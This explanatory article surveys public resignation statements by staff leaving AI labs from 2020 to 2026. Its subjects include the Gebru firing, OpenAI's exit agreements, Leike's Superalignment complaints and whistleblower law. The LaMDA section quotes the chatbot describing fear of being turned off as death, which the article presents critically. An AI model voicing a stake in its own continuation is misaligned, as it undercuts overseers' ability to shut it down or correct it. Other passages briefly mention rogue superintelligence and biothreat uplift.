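# Public resignation statements by staff leaving AI labs, 2020–2026

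## How did leaving an AI lab become a public act?

An exit statement is someone's public account of why they left an AI company or what they saw there. Since 2020 people have published them as threads on Twitter (now X), forum posts, essays, interviews and court filings. Most of the writers worked at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some wrote about harm that AI products already cause, and others about the technology's path towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do most intellectual work about as well as people, and then superintelligence, which would be far more capable than people at nearly all of it. Many had worked on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend.

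The audience for these statements has grown greatly. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, one post announcing a resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 drew more than 100 million views within days. The earliest well-known case reached far fewer people and concerned a different subject. It began with a dispute at Google over a research paper, and the two sides never agreed on whether the person at the centre had resigned.

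### Gebru and Mitchell at Google

Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, was known for research showing that facial recognition software was less accurate on women and people of colour. In autumn 2020 she and several co-authors, four of them also at Google, submitted a conference paper on large language models, AI systems that learn to write from large amounts of text. Google's search engine already relied on one. On the evening of 2 December she announced on Twitter that the company had forced her out.

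Two days later, MIT Technology Review had a draft of the paper from Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington and one of its co-authors. *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) describes four risks covered in the draft. First, training uses a lot of energy. The draft cited an estimate that one especially energy-intensive training method would emit 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, about as much as five average American cars emit over their lifetimes. Second, the training data, scraped from the internet, is too large to document, so nobody can properly check it for racist or abusive language. Third, research on models that manipulate language well takes effort away from models that might understand it. Fourth, fluent text can fool people or contain errors that go unnoticed. The draft gave the example of Facebook's translation software, which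 in 2017 translated a Palestinian man's "good morning" as "attack them" in Hebrew, leading to his arrest.

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Bender, Gebru and others, is fairly mild in its published version. It recommends weighing the environmental and financial costs first and documenting datasets carefully. Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, raised two objections in an email to staff, which Platformer published in full in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. He wrote that the authors had given internal reviewers one day's notice instead of the required two weeks, and that they had ignored newer research on making models more efficient and less biased.

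The complaint about missing research is only partly right. MIT Technology Review counted 128 references in the draft and found that it did mention several efforts to shrink models and measure their bias, but argued that they had not gone far enough. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, wrote on Twitter that reviewers had checked his own submissions for sensitive material, "never for the quality of the literature review". Gebru and Dean seem to have meant different things by the notice period. Gebru wrote that she had told the public relations and policy staff about the paper before she started writing, and had sent the draft to more than 30 researchers. Dean was counting from the formal submission, so both could be right.

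Two emails bear on whether she resigned. Google had told her to retract the paper or remove the Google authors' names from it, and she replied to her superiors with conditions. By Dean's account, these included being told the identity of everyone he and a colleague had consulted in the review. If Google refused, she wrote, she would work out a date to leave. She sent the other email to an internal list called Brain Women and Allies. In it, she advised colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity "because it doesn't make a difference", described the order to retract, and suggested seeking pressure from outside the company.

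Gebru said that Google fired her, but Dean told staff, "We accept and respect her decision to resign from Google." *Google ethics researcher's departure renews worries the company is silencing whistleblowers* (Kahn, 2020) reports that Gebru told Bloomberg that she had offered to resign after a transition period and that Google had responded by accepting her resignation with immediate effect. Google cited her message to the list, which it called "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager". Margaret Mitchell, who co-led the team with Gebru, said in a tweet reproduced by The Next Web (2020) that she had received the email in question and that Gebru "didn't even mention resignation". That is hard to reconcile with what Gebru told Bloomberg, unless Mitchell meant only that Gebru hadn't used the word.

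Gebru and Google agree on most of the facts. Gebru made a conditional offer to leave later, and Google refused the conditions and chose the date itself. The strongest evidence against calling this a resignation is that Google justified the earlier date by alleging misconduct, which it had no need to do if it was only accepting her notice.

More than 1,400 Google employees signed a letter of protest. On 9 December Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, sent a companywide memo saying he was sorry that Gebru's departure had "seeded doubts" among staff, and promising a further inquiry. Gebru paraphrased the memo in Axios' *Google CEO's memo on AI expert's ouster draws fire* (2020) as "I'm sorry for how it played out", with no apology for what the company had done to her.

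Google fired Mitchell on 19 February 2021. She had also worked on the paper, and Bender (2022) lists her among the collaborators in slides for a talk on *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*. Mitchell's exit statement, if it counts as one, was a tweet reading "I'm fired." Google had cut off her network access a month earlier, and said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2021) that an account had "exfiltrated thousands of files" and shared them with several outside accounts. Google said it fired her for multiple violations of its code of conduct and security policies, including the removal of confidential documents and other employees' private data.

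According to a source in Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021), Mitchell had been searching corporate correspondence for evidence to support Gebru's claims of discrimination and harassment. This account doesn't conflict with Google's, and both may well describe the same act, which Google treated as a security breach and Mitchell's supporters could call collecting evidence. On the day it fired Mitchell, Google told staff that it had finished investigating Gebru's exit. It announced policy changes, including tying executive pay to diversity goals, but did not release the findings. Outsiders therefore had no good way to judge whether Google would have dismissed someone else for handling files the same way.

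### The quiet exits from OpenAI

Less than four weeks after Gebru's tweet, several senior people began to leave OpenAI, and they explained very little. On 29 December 2020 OpenAI (2020) announced the departure of Dario Amodei, its vice president of research. He and "a handful of OpenAI colleagues" were planning a project that would probably focus "less on product development and more on research". Sam Altman, the chief executive, wished them well and looked forward to "a collaborative relationship". According to the announcement, Amodei had told a staff meeting earlier that month that he was proud of their work together and that everyone shared the goal of safe AGI. The project became Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's main competitors.

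Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, left about a month after the announcement. His public note was short and friendly, with no complaints about the company. He wanted to work on more theoretical questions in alignment, and later in 2021 he founded a nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, to do so.

In a November 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Amodei denied that he had left OpenAI over its deal with Microsoft or because he objected to selling products. He had himself helped to commercialise GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. He said the disagreement was about how to do this, how cautious and honest to be, and whether people could trust the organisation doing it. He had come to think it was unproductive to argue with someone else's vision from the inside, and better to leave with people he trusted and pursue his own.

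Amodei's later account doesn't contradict the 2020 announcement, but it shows how much was left out. The announcement described a difference in emphasis between research and products and didn't mention a disagreement over trust. The later account also needs some discounting, because by 2024 Amodei ran a rival company whose reputation rested partly on being careful, which gave him a reason to remember the split as a matter of principle. The early silence is weak evidence of what anyone thought, particularly since OpenAI was later found to have used exit contracts that forbade criticism.

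### Lemoine and LaMDA

Blake Lemoine explained his case at length, mostly before he left Google. He was an engineer who tested LaMDA, an unreleased system for building chatbots, for hate speech and other toxic behaviour. Talking to it persuaded him that it was sentient, and in April 2022 he made that argument in a document he shared with Google's top executives. On 6 June he wrote on Medium, a blogging site, that the company had put him on paid leave and might fire him soon. The Washington Post brought the story to the general public on 11 June, and Lemoine posted a long transcript on Medium. Google confirmed on 22 July that it had dismissed him, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *Google fires software engineer who claimed its AI chatbot is sentient* (2022).

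Lemoine's evidence came from his conversations with LaMDA. *LaMDA Comes Alive?*, an article from the online teaching company DeepLearning.AI, describes nine transcribed exchanges between Google researchers and the model. 9to5Google quoted the internal document in which he argued that LaMDA used language more creatively than any earlier system, had feelings and subjective experiences, and wanted to share "a rich inner life". In the most widely quoted exchange, which CNN (2022) and others printed, Lemoine asked what it was afraid of. LaMDA's reply described a deep fear of being turned off, which "would be exactly like death for me".

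All of this evidence is LaMDA's own output. The system had learned from human writing and chose the highest-rated of its possible replies. One should expect such a system to give a fluent, human-sounding answer when asked what it fears, whether or not it feels anything, so the transcripts can't show which is true. Mitchell, by then outside Google, wrote in a tweet quoted in Engadget's *Google fires researcher who claimed LaMDA AI was sentient* that such systems are "modeling how people express communicative intent". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called Lemoine's claims "nonsense on stilts". Kahn (2022), in *A.I. experts say the Google researcher's claim that his chatbot became 'sentient'*, wrote that if AI researchers could agree on one thing, it was that Lemoine was wrong.

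Google said that a team including ethicists and technologists had reviewed Lemoine's concerns and found no evidence of sentience and "lots of evidence against it". It also said that LaMDA had gone through 11 reviews. The objection about transcripts removes Lemoine's reasons for believing that LaMDA was sentient, but it doesn't show that LaMDA wasn't. Not everyone at Google dismissed the subject. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president there, had just written in *The Economist* about his own conversations with such a system: "I felt the ground shift under my feet." Gebru and Mitchell said they had warned Google that people might come to believe the technology was sentient. The paper that Google wanted Gebru to retract had a section on how easily fluent text misleads readers.

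Google said it had dismissed Lemoine for persistently violating "clear employment and data security policies", including the duty to safeguard product information. It did not cite his opinion as a reason. It had given a similar reason for dismissing Mitchell. In Lemoine's case the reason is easy to believe, since he had published conversations with an unreleased product. It is also the easiest reason for any employer to give, because it is hard to speak publicly about one's work without disclosing something.

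### Hinton

Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google was the first to make the dangers of AI in general front-page news. Hinton, then 75, had done much of the basic research behind modern neural networks and had spent ten years overseeing a Google research team in Toronto. He explained his decision in a *New York Times* interview published on 1 May 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT. He no longer thought general AI was decades away. Fortune (2023) quotes him telling another interviewer that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether AI systems would become more intelligent than people. He now thought they were very close to doing so, and asked, "How do we survive that?"

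The newspaper's account gave the impression that Hinton had quit to criticise Google, and he corrected it on Twitter the same day. DW quotes him as writing that he had left so that he could "talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this impacts Google". He added that "Google has acted very responsibly." The Christian Science Monitor's *Heed the warning signs* reports that he also wanted to say good things about Google, and that these would be "much more credible if I'm not at Google anymore".

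Jeff Dean, who had written the staff email about Gebru, replied for Google. This time he spoke of "foundational breakthroughs" and thanked Hinton for decades of contributions, according to The Canadian Press' *'Godfather of AI' quits Google to talk more openly*. Google risked very little by thanking Hinton, because he had based his warning on his judgement as a scientist, not on anything he had seen inside the company, and had just vouched for its conduct.

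### What kind of exit, and against whom

How much the public learns about an exit depends partly on whether it is amicable. When Google pushed people out, the public could compare two hostile accounts, and documents such as Gebru's and Dean's messages came out within days. Each amicable departure from OpenAI produced a single text, which everyone involved had reason to keep pleasant.

The target of the criticism matters at least as much. Gebru and Mitchell criticized one employer over matters such as who ordered what and when, which emails can partly settle. Hinton's claim was about the technology wherever anyone builds it, so Google's files could never have settled it. Lemoine's claim was about one company's product, but nobody could check it without some theory of what sentience is.

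Gebru wrote within hours, when the events were fresh but she was still in the middle of a dispute. Amodei gave his fuller account years later, when he had more distance but also a company to promote.

In May 2024, Jan Leike, who co-led a team at OpenAI working on the alignment of superintelligence, posted a thread on X giving the company's handling of safety as his reason for leaving. Nobody in the earlier group had left a frontier lab by undisputed choice and promptly given that reason.

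## Were departing staff free to speak?

On 17 May 2024, the day Leike posted his thread, the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper gave a reason why so few of his former colleagues had explained why they left. In *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (2024), she reported that she had seen the exit documents OpenAI gave departing staff, which barred them for life from criticizing the company.

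People often use "NDA" for two different restrictions. A confidentiality agreement forbids a former employee to reveal a company's private information, such as training methods or unreleased products. The employee can still call the company reckless, but may have to leave out the evidence. A non-disparagement agreement forbids the criticism itself, even if it is true and based on public facts.

OpenAI used people's vested equity to get them to accept such a ban. Startups pay staff partly in shares or similar units, which employees earn in instalments over several years. Once an instalment has vested, employees think of it as theirs. At OpenAI, equity often made up most of a person's expected pay. Because the company was private, staff couldn't sell their units on a stock exchange and had to wait for a tender offer, an occasional sale that the company organises.

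### How OpenAI's exit papers worked

The documents that set up OpenAI's holding company for staff equity required people who left to sign a general release, which is a promise not to bring legal claims, within 60 days or lose their vested units, which they had already earned. The release also contained a non-disparagement clause, as OpenAI later acknowledged in a memo quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Releases Former Employees From Controversial Exit Agreements*. According to Piper, the ban on criticism had no end date, and even admitting that the agreement existed would break it.

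Piper's second Vox article, on 22 May, drew on hundreds of pages of leaked documents that showed how OpenAI collected signatures. In two cases the papers expired after seven days. When one person asked for another week to review them, a company representative replied that the deadline was seven days. Another was told by email that not signing "could impact your equity". After one former employee declined to sign and found a lawyer, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his units and told him instead that he would be excluded from future tender offers. Exclusion is nearly as bad as cancellation for someone who has no other way to sell.

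Signing carried its own risk. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the signers as personally liable, without limit, for any financial or reputational harm they later caused the company. In principle, a critical blog post could have cost a signer more than they owned. No court tested this, but anyone considering such a post would have had to take the risk seriously.

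Because of the secrecy clause, outsiders couldn't tell a satisfied former employee from one who had signed away the right to complain. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the equity provision dated from 2019, so it already existed when Dario Amodei and his colleagues left at the end of 2020. It is unknown whether any of them signed.

### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, quit in April 2024. He wrote that he quit after "losing confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI". He refused to sign the exit papers because he wanted to remain able to criticise the company.

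He found the equity he was giving up hard to value, but guessed it was at least 85% of his family's net worth. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity at nearly $2 million. He said his family was doing fine and that he didn't know whether the sacrifice had been worth it.

Kokotajlo didn't have to give up his equity in the end, though he believed it was gone when Piper's first article appeared. Within a week, OpenAI had promised in writing not to cancel anyone's vested units, whether or not they had signed. Sayidali and colleagues attribute the reversal to press coverage. Kokotajlo's case is still good evidence about the threat, because he acted believing OpenAI would carry it out, when nobody could have authoritatively told him otherwise.

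Refusing the exit papers did not leave him entirely free to speak, because the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined still applied. He could say that he had lost confidence in OpenAI, but not necessarily what he had seen there to cause it.

### The apology and the release

OpenAI first told Piper that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Sources close to the company told her that they understood this to be a change of policy. When she asked OpenAI whether the policy had changed, a spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

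Altman apologised on X on 18 May. He repeated that OpenAI had never clawed anything back, but conceded that the exit papers had contained a provision for cancelling equity, which he said should never have been there. He called it one of the few times he had been truly embarrassed while running the company, and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have."

The leaked documents made that hard to accept. Altman had signed the holding company's incorporation papers on 10 April 2023. Besides the 60-day rule, they allowed the company to reduce the vested equity of anyone it dismissed to zero, "at the sole and absolute discretion of the company", and to choose who could take part in tender offers. Gizmodo took the documents to suggest that Altman did know. His signature shows that he had the terms in front of him, but it doesn't prove he knew them, because chief executives sign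 many papers that lawyers have drafted. Kwon's position was more awkward, because he had signed a separation letter that stated the 60-day condition in plain language, yet he told staff that the team had caught the problem only about a month earlier.

Altman also claimed that OpenAI never took back any equity. That may well be true, but it is weak evidence that staff were free to speak, because the company never has to carry out the threat if nearly everyone signs and keeps quiet.

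On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former staff that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units". It also dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former staff from existing clauses, except where the company had also promised not to criticise them. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described those released as "a majority" of past employees.

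The exception for mutual clauses left some people under the ban. These may have been the people outsiders most wanted to hear from, since senior staff are in a better position to negotiate such clauses. Readers on LessWrong pointed out that nobody had confirmed that every former employee received the message, and that anyone still under the old terms couldn't say so. Former employees who were free could say so, as Cullen O'Keefe, formerly a policy researcher at OpenAI, did when he wrote that he had no non-disparagement obligations to the company.

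### Aschenbrenner and the charge of leaking

The confidentiality agreements stayed in place when OpenAI dropped its ban on criticism, and a company can dismiss someone for breaking one. In April 2024 OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on Leike's team, for allegedly leaking information.

Aschenbrenner gave his side in a June interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said he had written a memo calling the company's protection against theft by foreign states badly inadequate. After a major security incident, he shared it with members of the board, and the company reprimanded him. He had also declined to sign the November 2023 staff letter demanding that the board resign after it removed Altman. He said the alleged leak was a brainstorming document about preparing for AGI, which he had sent to three outside researchers for feedback after removing anything sensitive. He said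 people at OpenAI did this all the time. When he asked what in the document was confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028.

OpenAI told *The New York Times* in July that it appreciated the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised and that they had not led to his dismissal. It disputed his description of its security and said it had dealt with the incident and informed the board before he joined.

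Aschenbrenner doesn't deny sharing the document, but he and OpenAI disagree over whether it was confidential and whether sharing it was the real reason he was fired. The document itself would help answer the first question. Answering the second would require knowing how OpenAI treated colleagues who had shared similar drafts. Neither side published that evidence, and his account remains the only detailed one.

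### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

In late June 2024, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote there that private information made him confident that Anthropic, like OpenAI, had asked staff to sign non-disparagement agreements and keep them secret.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied in the same discussion within days. He said that Anthropic had never tied such agreements to vested equity, but had included them by default in severance agreements, which give departing staff extra pay, and in some employment contracts outside the United States. The company had decided that this practice conflicted with its mission and had been removing the terms since 1 June. Anyone who had signed such an agreement was free to say that they had, and McCandlish regretted that some agreements had been "unclear on this point". He added that Anthropic would not enforce the old clauses against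 people who raised safety concerns.

The difference over equity is real, because someone who turns down severance loses an offer, whereas departing OpenAI staff stood to lose equity they had already earned. McCandlish's word "unclear" is harder to defend. Neel Nanda, a former Anthropic employee then working at Google DeepMind, replied that his agreement had explicitly forbidden him to mention that it existed. Anthropic had since released him from it. He acknowledged that McCandlish might not have known.

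At Google DeepMind the issue surfaced more than two years later. *The Washington Post* examined a British employment contract that banned the employee from criticizing Google for life. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) reports that staff began checking their own contracts after Sofia Liguori, an engineer who left in October 2026, told the BBC that she had decided to ignore hers. Google replied that it didn't apply the restriction to former employees and had removed it from new contracts, but the staff wanted it removed from the old ones too.

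It is reasonable to want that, since Google can revise a statement about its intentions more easily than a contract. British law protects some disclosures in the public interest, even by former staff, so part of the ban may be void. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes one employee who thought this hardly mattered, because even if the clause isn't enforceable, "the reason is to basically intimidate people."

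### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI released its former staff, 13 current and former employees of AI labs published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI, including Kokotajlo and William Saunders, who had at first given no reason for leaving. The other two were Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Nanda, the only current employee of any lab to give a name. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The computer scientists Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

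The signatories started from the fact that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems and have little obligation to tell anyone. Until governments can oversee these companies effectively, staff are among the few people who can hold them to account. But confidentiality agreements prevent staff from speaking to anyone except the company, and ordinary whistleblower protection mostly covers illegal acts, while many of the dangers in question aren't illegal yet. They asked companies to commit to four things:

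- no agreements against risk-related criticism, and no retaliation through vested pay
- an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body
- a culture in which staff can discuss risks openly, including in public, while protecting trade secrets
- no retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed

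OpenAI told reporters that it was proud of its safety record, agreed that rigorous debate was crucial, and already had an anonymous hotline. Google declined to comment to *The New York Times*. By then OpenAI had granted much of the signatories' request about criticism. Its hotline was internal, though, and the signatories wanted a channel that also reached people outside the company.

AI labs have most reason to refuse the request about confidential information, because rivals could use their training methods and details of a dangerous capability could help someone reproduce it. Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, raised a different objection on X. He thought some kind of whistleblower protection was sensible, but warned that if safety staff reserved the right to go public whenever they felt morally obliged to, product teams would stop inviting them to sensitive meetings, and the people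 best placed to notice a problem would hear less.

The signatories had partly anticipated this objection. They accepted that people should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily, and that concerns should first go through an adequate anonymous process once one exists. This leaves open who decides whether a process is adequate or has failed. Achiam's worry stands if the employee decides, but the promise gives employees little protection if the company does. An independent body could decide, but the companies would first have to agree to one. The request about criticism doesn't raise this problem, because people can criticize a company without revealing any secrets.

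Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* also criticized the letter for how little it disclosed. The letter doesn't describe a single incident at any company. Some of the signatories' reticence presumably came from the agreements they were objecting to, though readers couldn't check how much.

### Whistleblower law in December 2026

Departing staff who haven't signed a ban on criticism don't need whistleblower law to publish an opinion that reveals nothing confidential. The law matters when they want to show evidence. In the United States, a worker's protection depends heavily on whom they tell, which is the main complaint in Politics and Rights Review's *Whistleblower Protection Should Follow the Warning* (2026).

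In July 2024 *The Washington Post* reported that OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They alleged that the company's agreements made staff waive their right to whistleblower rewards and get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities. OpenAI answered that its whistleblower policy protected the right to make such disclosures. The SEC announced no penalty against the company in the following year.

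The complaint relied on SEC Rule 21F-17, which forbids anyone to impede a person from communicating with the SEC. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali et al., 2026) explains that a contract can break this rule even if it never stopped anyone. The rule is in force and fairly strong, but it covers reports to the SEC about possible securities violations and doesn't protect public statements such as a thread on X.

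California's SB 53, a law aimed at frontier labs, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It protects employees who report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It also protects employees who report that a lab has broken the law's safety rules. Employees can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the power to act, and a lab can't use a contract to prevent this. The largest labs must also provide an anonymous internal channel. These clauses don't protect public posts.

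The whistleblower clauses in California's SB 53 exclude most of a lab's staff, because they cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) traces this narrow eligibility to late amendments. An engineer on a product team who came across such a risk would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of illegal conduct. Congress could also weaken SB 53. In September 2026 senators were negotiating a draft that would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

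The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover many more people, but it is still a bill. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it on 15 May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties, according to the official record of U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). It was still in committee in July 2026, and the National Whistleblower Center, a nonprofit, was still campaigning for it in October. Unless it passes before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

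The bill covers current and former employees and contractors who report breaches of federal law involving AI, or a substantial and specific danger to public safety, health or national security. They could report to a supervisor, a regulator, the attorney general or Congress. Companies couldn't enforce confidentiality agreements against them for such reports, and someone who suffered retaliation could get their job back with double back pay. Gitau and colleagues support the bill but find several gaps in it. For a danger that isn't illegal, the whistleblower would also have to show that the company failed to "appropriately respond", which gives the employer a defence. The bill doesn't mention public disclosure or equity, which by their figures makes up about half of an engineer's pay at Anthropic. They propose protecting public disclosure if official channels have failed or would be futile,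 or if the danger is serious and imminent.

The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive protects current and former workers, and since 2 August 2026 it has applied to people who report breaches of the EU's AI Act. The AI Office, which supervises the most capable models, has run an anonymous reporting channel since November 2025. The directive can also protect a public post if the writer first reported the breach to an authority and saw no appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases. Writers can go public straight away if they reasonably believe that the breach poses an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, that an authority would be unlikely to deal with it, or that they would face retaliation for reporting it there. The directive only covers breaches of EU law, so it wouldn't protect a warning about a risk that the AI Act doesn't regulate.

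## What did people leaving OpenAI say was wrong?

People leaving OpenAI objected to how the company divided its computing power and how fast it released products, and they questioned whether its leaders kept their word. Most of what they complained about was legal, so whistleblower law would have done little for them. The table lists the shorter statements, all by people who resigned.

| Name | Date | Role | Venue | Main claim |
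|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gretchen Krueger | May 2024 | Policy researcher | Thread on X | OpenAI needed better decision-making, accountability and transparency |
| Suchir Balaji | October 2024 | Researcher | Newspaper interview and personal website | Training ChatGPT on copyrighted work probably wasn't legal |
| Richard Ngo | November 2024 | Governance researcher | Staff message, posted on X | He found it harder to trust that his work there would do lasting good |
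| Rosie Campbell | November 2024 | Safety and policy researcher | Staff message, posted on Substack | OpenAI no longer had a place for her kind of research |
| Steven Adler | January 2025 | Safety researcher | Thread on X | The race to AGI is a "very risky gamble" |
| Tom Cunningham | September 2025 | Economist | Staff message, later reported by Wired | Economic research was turning into advocacy |
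| Zoë Hitzig | February 2026 | Research scientist | Newspaper essay | Advertising would tempt OpenAI to break its own rules |
| Caitlin Kalinowski | March 2026 | Head of robotics | Social media posts | OpenAI rushed its deal with the Pentagon |

### Safety work lacked resources and standing

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who was OpenAI's chief scientist and a cofounder. Its job was to work out how to control a superintelligence, and OpenAI admitted that it had no way of "preventing it from going rogue". The company promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute means the chips that train and run AI models.

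Sutskever announced on 14 May 2024 that he was leaving, and Leike soon posted "I resigned." Leike explained why on 17 May in a thread, which the blogger thezvi reprinted in full in *OpenAI*. He began with his team's achievements, including InstructGPT, an early language model trained on people's ratings of its answers. He said leaving was one of the hardest things he had ever done, because people urgently need to learn how to control AI systems much smarter than themselves. He had joined because he thought OpenAI was the best place in the world for that research. But he had disagreed with its leaders about the company's core priorities for quite some time, and they had finally reached a "breaking point".

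Jan Leike wanted OpenAI to put much more effort into preparing for the next generations of models, including their security, monitoring and effects on society, and he worried that it wasn't on course to get these things right. He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get compute. Building machines smarter than people was inherently dangerous, he wrote, yet "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He said OpenAI had to become a "safety-first AGI company". He ended by asking its staff to act with the seriousness their work called for, and told them the world was counting on them.

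Leike named none of the leaders he disagreed with and didn't mention the 20% promise. Four days later, Kahn (2024) reported on the promise in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. Half a dozen people familiar with the team told him that it never got close to a fifth of the compute OpenAI had in July 2023, and that senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips. Five of them said the problem got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members fired Altman and staff forced his return, and one said it had been there from the start.

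In April 2026 *The New Yorker* reported that the team had between 1% and 2% of the company's compute, according to four people who worked on or closely with it (quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*). A researcher on the team said that most of this was on the oldest chips. When Leike complained to Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, she told him to stop pressing and said the compute commitment had never been realistic. OpenAI disputes that it reserved the better hardware for profitable work.

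The two percentages have different bases. OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had in July 2023, while the 1–2% is a share of its total compute, which was growing fast. If the total had tripled, 2% of it would equal 6% of the original stock, still far short of 20%. Kahn reports that nobody ever told the team how to count the 20%. OpenAI could also have said that the promise ran for four years and that most of the chips would come late, but it gave up that defence when it closed the team after ten months and moved its roughly 25 members elsewhere. Because compute was growing so quickly, a fifth of the 2023 stock would have become easier to provide every year.

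Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied together on X the day after Leike's thread. They thanked him and wrote that the company's safety work had to keep improving to "match the stakes of each new model". Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) also quotes their assurance that they would delay a model's release if it hadn't met their safety bar. They favoured careful testing of models under development over theoretical work on future ones. Many researchers share that preference, but it doesn't address the complaint about compute. Leike joined Anthropic later that month, and from then on he had a competitor's interest in the argument. Not all the anonymous sources who backed him had that interest, and several were afraid of losing their jobs or equity.

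William Saunders left the Superalignment team in February 2024. In interviews that summer, he said he had come to wonder whether OpenAI was more like the Apollo programme, which planned carefully for failure, or the *Titanic*. He testified to a Senate subcommittee on 17 September 2024 that he had lost faith that OpenAI would make responsible decisions about AGI on its own. He thought AGI could plausibly arrive in as little as three years.

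Saunders also made two claims that outsiders could test. He said that OpenAI's new o1 model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, and OpenAI had said much the same in its published safety assessment of o1. He also said that for long periods he and hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed the company's access controls and stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4. Nobody has publicly confirmed this second claim, though it fits Aschenbrenner's complaint about weak security. The two men worked on the same team, however, and may have been describing the same weaknesses.

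Safety staff kept leaving OpenAI after the May departures, which Axios had thought at least as likely to be the "last gasp of dissent" as a sign of a deeper split. Kokotajlo estimated in Fortune (2024) that nearly half of the staff working on AGI safety had left by August. OpenAI broke up its AGI Readiness team in October and, in February 2026, its Mission Alignment team, which Gizmodo describes as Superalignment's apparent successor. In Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, a former employee said details of safety procedures were "very siloed", which made it hard to tell from inside the company what it had promised and whether it had kept its word.

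Closing a team doesn't prove that its work has stopped, and OpenAI said each time that it was spreading the people or projects across the company. Altman gave a different explanation for the departures. He told *The New Yorker*, in a remark Tech Brew reproduces, that his "vibes don't match a lot of the traditional AI-safety stuff", though OpenAI would still run safety projects, "or at least safety-adjacent projects". When the magazine asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety, meaning preventing human extinction, a company representative answered, "That's not, like, a thing." Altman and his critics seem to agree that OpenAI moved away from the kind of research Superalignment did, but disagree about whether it should have.

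### Neither the company nor the world was ready

Miles Brundage left in October 2024 on much better terms. He had spent six years at OpenAI, most recently advising its executives and board on readiness for AGI, and he called it his dream job. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he wrote that no frontier lab, including OpenAI, was ready for AGI, and that "the world is also not ready." By readiness he meant being able to develop, deploy and govern increasingly capable AI safely, securely and for everyone's benefit.

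He didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial, and he distinguished it from whether the company was on track to be ready in time. That would depend on its safety culture, on regulation and on how hard the technical problems turned out to be. His argument for regulation would apply to any lab. Companies bear only part of any harm their systems cause, so they have too little reason to prevent it. They also can't verify how careful their rivals are, so each expects the others to cut corners and feels pressure to do the same.

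His reasons for leaving were mostly about independence. OpenAI's review of what staff could publish had become too restrictive for him, although he thought some limits were reasonable and had helped write the rules. He also found it hard to be impartial about an organisation whose people he worked with every day, and thought the public was right to be suspicious of policy ideas from industry. He praised his colleagues, welcomed recent additions to the board and advised most people with the chance to work at OpenAI to take it.

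OpenAI offered to support Brundage's next project with money, free use of its models and early access to new ones, without reviewing his work before publication. He hadn't decided whether to accept, because doing so might compromise his independence or make people doubt it. Obsolete's *End of an Era* reports that OpenAI disbanded his team as he left. Campbell, who had worked with him, resigned the next month, partly for that reason. Futurism quotes her as saying she was "unsettled by some of the shifts" of the previous year.

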